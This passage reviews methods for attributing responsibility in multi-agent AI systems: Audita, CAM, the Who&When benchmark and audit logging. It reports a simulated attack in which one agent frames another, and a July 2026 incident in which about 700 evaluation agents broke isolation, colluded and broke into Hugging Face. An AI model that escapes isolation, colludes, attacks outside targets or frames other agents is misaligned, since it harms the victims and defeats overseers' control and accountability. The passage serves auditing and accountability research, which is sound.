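In one experiment, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems, and the experimenters introduced faults. In 138 of the 145 failures they analysed, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. The solver had made a mistake, and the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had followed its declared rule for combining answers. A method that identifies only one responsible agent would miss the other. However, this finding depends on the duty the experimenters gave the aggregator.

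Du and Chen measured the distance between each method's grades and the correct ones. A language model that read the whole log had an average error of 0.589. Changing one step at a time gave 0.408, and the Shapley value gave 0.223. Audita's error was 0.159 when it judged agents only by their registered duties, without access to the right answers. But on the smallest of the three models tested, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita, 0.041 against 0.111.

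A second experiment simulated accidents in a robot facility, with 300 cases of each type:

| What happened | Audita | Model reads the log | One step changed at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two commands was enough to cause harm | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| The same two commands, but one never took effect | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A halt stopped one command and a later one did the harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
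| A supervisor failed to order a halt | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A mistake passed down a chain of agents | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first two types have identical transcripts, so a model with only the text gives the same answer for both and can be right about only one. Audita distinguishes them because it also has a record of what each command did. In another 300 accidents that no agent had caused, Audita attributed none to an agent, while the language models picked an agent every time, even though "none" was an option.

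Audita's perfect scores show that it applies its definitions of cause, degree and duty correctly in the simulation. They don't show that the definitions are right, because Du and Chen used the same definitions, in separate software, to calculate the correct answers. The main language model in the comparison, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024, so a current model might do better. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on physical robots.

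### Framing another agent

An agent that understands how investigators assign responsibility can exploit the method. For example, an attacker can follow the rule "if a message arrives from the victim, do harm and cite that message; otherwise behave". The victim's harmless message then passes the but-for test, and an accurate rerun confirms this. In 600 simulated incidents, this attack and a similar one always raised the victim's degree of responsibility to 1.

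Audita never classified the victim as culpable, because the victim had broken no duty. It also applied the Halpern-Pearl definition a second time to identify what had made the victim's message decisive, which was the attacker's conduct. This is a practical answer to cases like the one in which an assassin poisons coffee only because a bodyguard has put an antidote in it. But the result depends on a standard for how the attacker should have behaved, either registered before the incident or declared by the investigator afterwards.

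### When exact computation becomes too slow

Audita searches every combination of candidate messages. A query took 0.92 seconds with 8 candidates, 15 seconds with 12, and 62 seconds with 14. Du and Chen put the limit at about 8 candidates if the query must finish within a second. An investigator can usually wait longer, but the time roughly doubles with each added candidate. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days.

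The analysis can also miss what agents do outside the recorded channel. When the experimenters moved 31% of the coordination off that channel, Audita could not detect 15.7% of the responsibility, but it still did not wrongly blame any agent.

### Which parts of the work matter

CAM addresses the more general question of which parts of the intermediate work a correct program depends on when a team of agents writes software. Lyu and colleagues mainly studied MetaGPT, in which agents take roles such as product manager. They divided its intermediate output into 12 features, including the problem statement, the data structures and the required software packages.

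The method starts with problems that the team solved. A language model rewrites one or more features to contain a plausible error, and the team runs again. If the program now fails, and no smaller set of errors would have made it fail, the rewritten features are an important combination. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, they are jointly a but-for cause of the original success. There are 1,585 combinations of up to five features, so CAM tries the most promising ones in at most 100 runs per problem.

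A feature's score for one problem is the sum of $1/|S|^2$ over all the important combinations $S$ that contain it. A feature that can ruin the program alone scores 1, while one that belongs to two harmful pairs scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 whether the feature belonged to one harmful pair or two. CAM's score therefore reflects how many ways a feature can matter, which Baier and colleagues criticised the older measure for ignoring.

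When the researchers averaged the scores within each of 12 pairings of a language model with a set of problems, the problem statement and the data structures were among the top five features in all 12. The choice of programming language usually mattered only in combination with other errors. Of the important combinations that included it, 78.8% also needed an error elsewhere. Checking each agent's work separately could miss such failures. CAM's rankings agreed well with those of human annotators, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

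To test whether the rankings were useful, Lyu and colleagues took 216 failures and improved the three top-ranked features in each. This repaired 73.6% of them, compared with 27.8% for three features chosen at random and 39.4% for the three longest. The ranking clearly helps to decide where to look first, but it does not identify the cause of a particular failure, because it comes from other problems that the team had solved. A repair also does not prove that the original feature was faulty, because a clearer problem statement may give the agents help they did not have before.

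### How often models find the failing step

Many developers have only a log and cannot rerun the system. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Who&When benchmark for this situation. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems, and three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure.

The label marks the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming that later agents then act correctly too. Suppose one agent makes a fatal mistake and another later makes an unrelated one that would also have been fatal. The task would succeed if the first mistake and everything after it were corrected, so the benchmark attributes the failure to the first agent alone. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the two mistakes would jointly be the cause.

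The experts worked from the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before the group discussed them. Du and Chen also found that in 58.7% of the logs, an agent with a duty to check or direct the work said nothing during the decisive error and was not labeled as responsible. An answer can therefore be marked wrong on this benchmark even if it is a reasonable judgment about responsibility.

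In 2025, the best methods correctly identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the failing step in only 14.2%. Luo and colleagues have since cut each log down to the steps that seem connected to the final result before giving it to a model. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models to find the failing step. Judging from their percentages, they tested the models on 63 short logs and 28 long ones.

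| Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.9% | 47.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, on a benchmark of longer logs | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The tests used different logs, and only some gave the model the task's correct answer, so small differences between their results mean little. Long logs remain much harder. The last row comes from 1,140 logs with an average of 156 steps. On the long Who&When logs, Zheng and colleagues report a best result of 39.3% (11 out of 28).

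A model's internal activity may contain more of the relevant information than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Qwen model. The classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers found it in at most 14.3%. The classifier learned from other labelled logs in the same benchmark, so part of its success may come from patterns specific to that benchmark.

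Audita's advantage seems to come from reruns. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita found the right step in 32.1% of cases, compared with 25.5% to 33.7% for ordinary prompting of the same model.

### Behind the agent that acted

Finding the step where a failure occurred may identify only the agent that carried out the action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent A that delegates a task to an agent B. B uses another company's add-on, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or how the system selected the add-on. An investigator would see B as the source of the problem and have no way to trace it to the add-on's developer, to A, or to the person who gave A its instructions.

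The context of an action can disappear in the same way. For example, a rule might block an agent's first version of an email, and a person might approve the second version before the agent sends it. If the log contains only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent evaded or followed the rule, or whether the person who approved the email shares responsibility.

Nian and colleagues list five conditions for a sound audit. The record must describe each relevant action in enough detail, include the surrounding retries and approvals, contain the information needed to check the rules, preserve the chain of delegation, and be protected against changes. Even in a long log, a missing field can make a question undecidable. Better record-keeping need not slow a system down much. In their test, checking actions before they ran and recording them securely added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

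Even a complete chain would not divide responsibility between the agents. If A's instruction and B's choice of add-on were both necessary for the leak, each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1. Deciding between them requires further facts, such as what each could have known about the add-on.

### An analysis of the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

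The analysis below identifies the information needed to apply each definition. It is not a finding by METR or anyone else about who was responsible. It treats the developer, who trained the agents, and the evaluator, who set up and supervised the test, as separate roles, even if one company filled both.

| Definition | Facts about the agents | Facts about the developer and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
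| Actual cause | How many agents were enough, and whether any one was indispensable | Whether different training or stronger isolation would have prevented the break-in |
| Power to prevent | Whether an agent could have stopped the others or alerted a person | Who could have stopped the agents, and what they knew in time |
| Blameworthiness | What each agent expected, and what refusing would have cost it | How likely a break-in should have seemed, and what better safeguards would have cost |
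| Group blame | What it would have cost the agents to agree to hold back | What the two could have achieved together, and at what cost |
| Intention | Which results gave the agents a reason to act | Whether a break-in served any purpose of theirs |

The number of participants does not determine an agent's degree of responsibility. If the 700 agents were interchangeable and any 50 could have carried out the break-in, 651 of them would have had to hold back to prevent it, so each agent's degree would be 1/651. If one agent contributed something no other agent could have supplied, its degree would be 1. The agents that communicated without joining count as causes only if their messages affected what the others did.

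The choice of variables matters even more here than in the lake example. If all the agents ran the same model, one could represent them as 700 separate decisions or as one shared policy. A change in training would alter the shared policy and therefore every agent's behaviour. If such a change would have prevented the attack, the developer's choice of training passes the but-for test, even when no individual agent's action does.

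To assess blameworthiness, the investigator has to consider what people could have expected before the evaluation. Suppose, with invented figures, that stronger isolation would have reduced the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1% at no extra cost. The degree of blameworthiness for leaving it out would be 0.04. The break-in itself does not raise this number, though it may be evidence that the 5% estimate was too low.

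METR found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a desire to learn how the evaluation scored them. To test for this intention, researchers could give similar agents that information in advance and check whether they still attacked a simulated target. If they did not, learning the scoring method was probably the goal, and breaking in was a means to it. This result would not show that the developer or evaluator intended either.

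Assessing harm to Hugging Face requires a default against which to compare its actual position. The natural choice is its position without the intrusion, but measuring the loss would require the company's own records. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between agents can produce failures beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. The evidence can also be spread across organisations. An exact rerun would need the agents, the evaluation and the relevant parts of the target as they were in July. Even then, a search over 700 candidates would be far beyond Audita's method unless investigators could treat many agents as interchangeable.

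California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The claim that the attack was foreseeable raises the same issue as the choice between an agent's actual beliefs and the beliefs it should have had, and the claim that it resulted from inadequate safeguards raises the counterfactual question of whether better ones would have prevented it. Because the defendant is the company, the court can consider both questions without dividing responsibility among the 700 agents.
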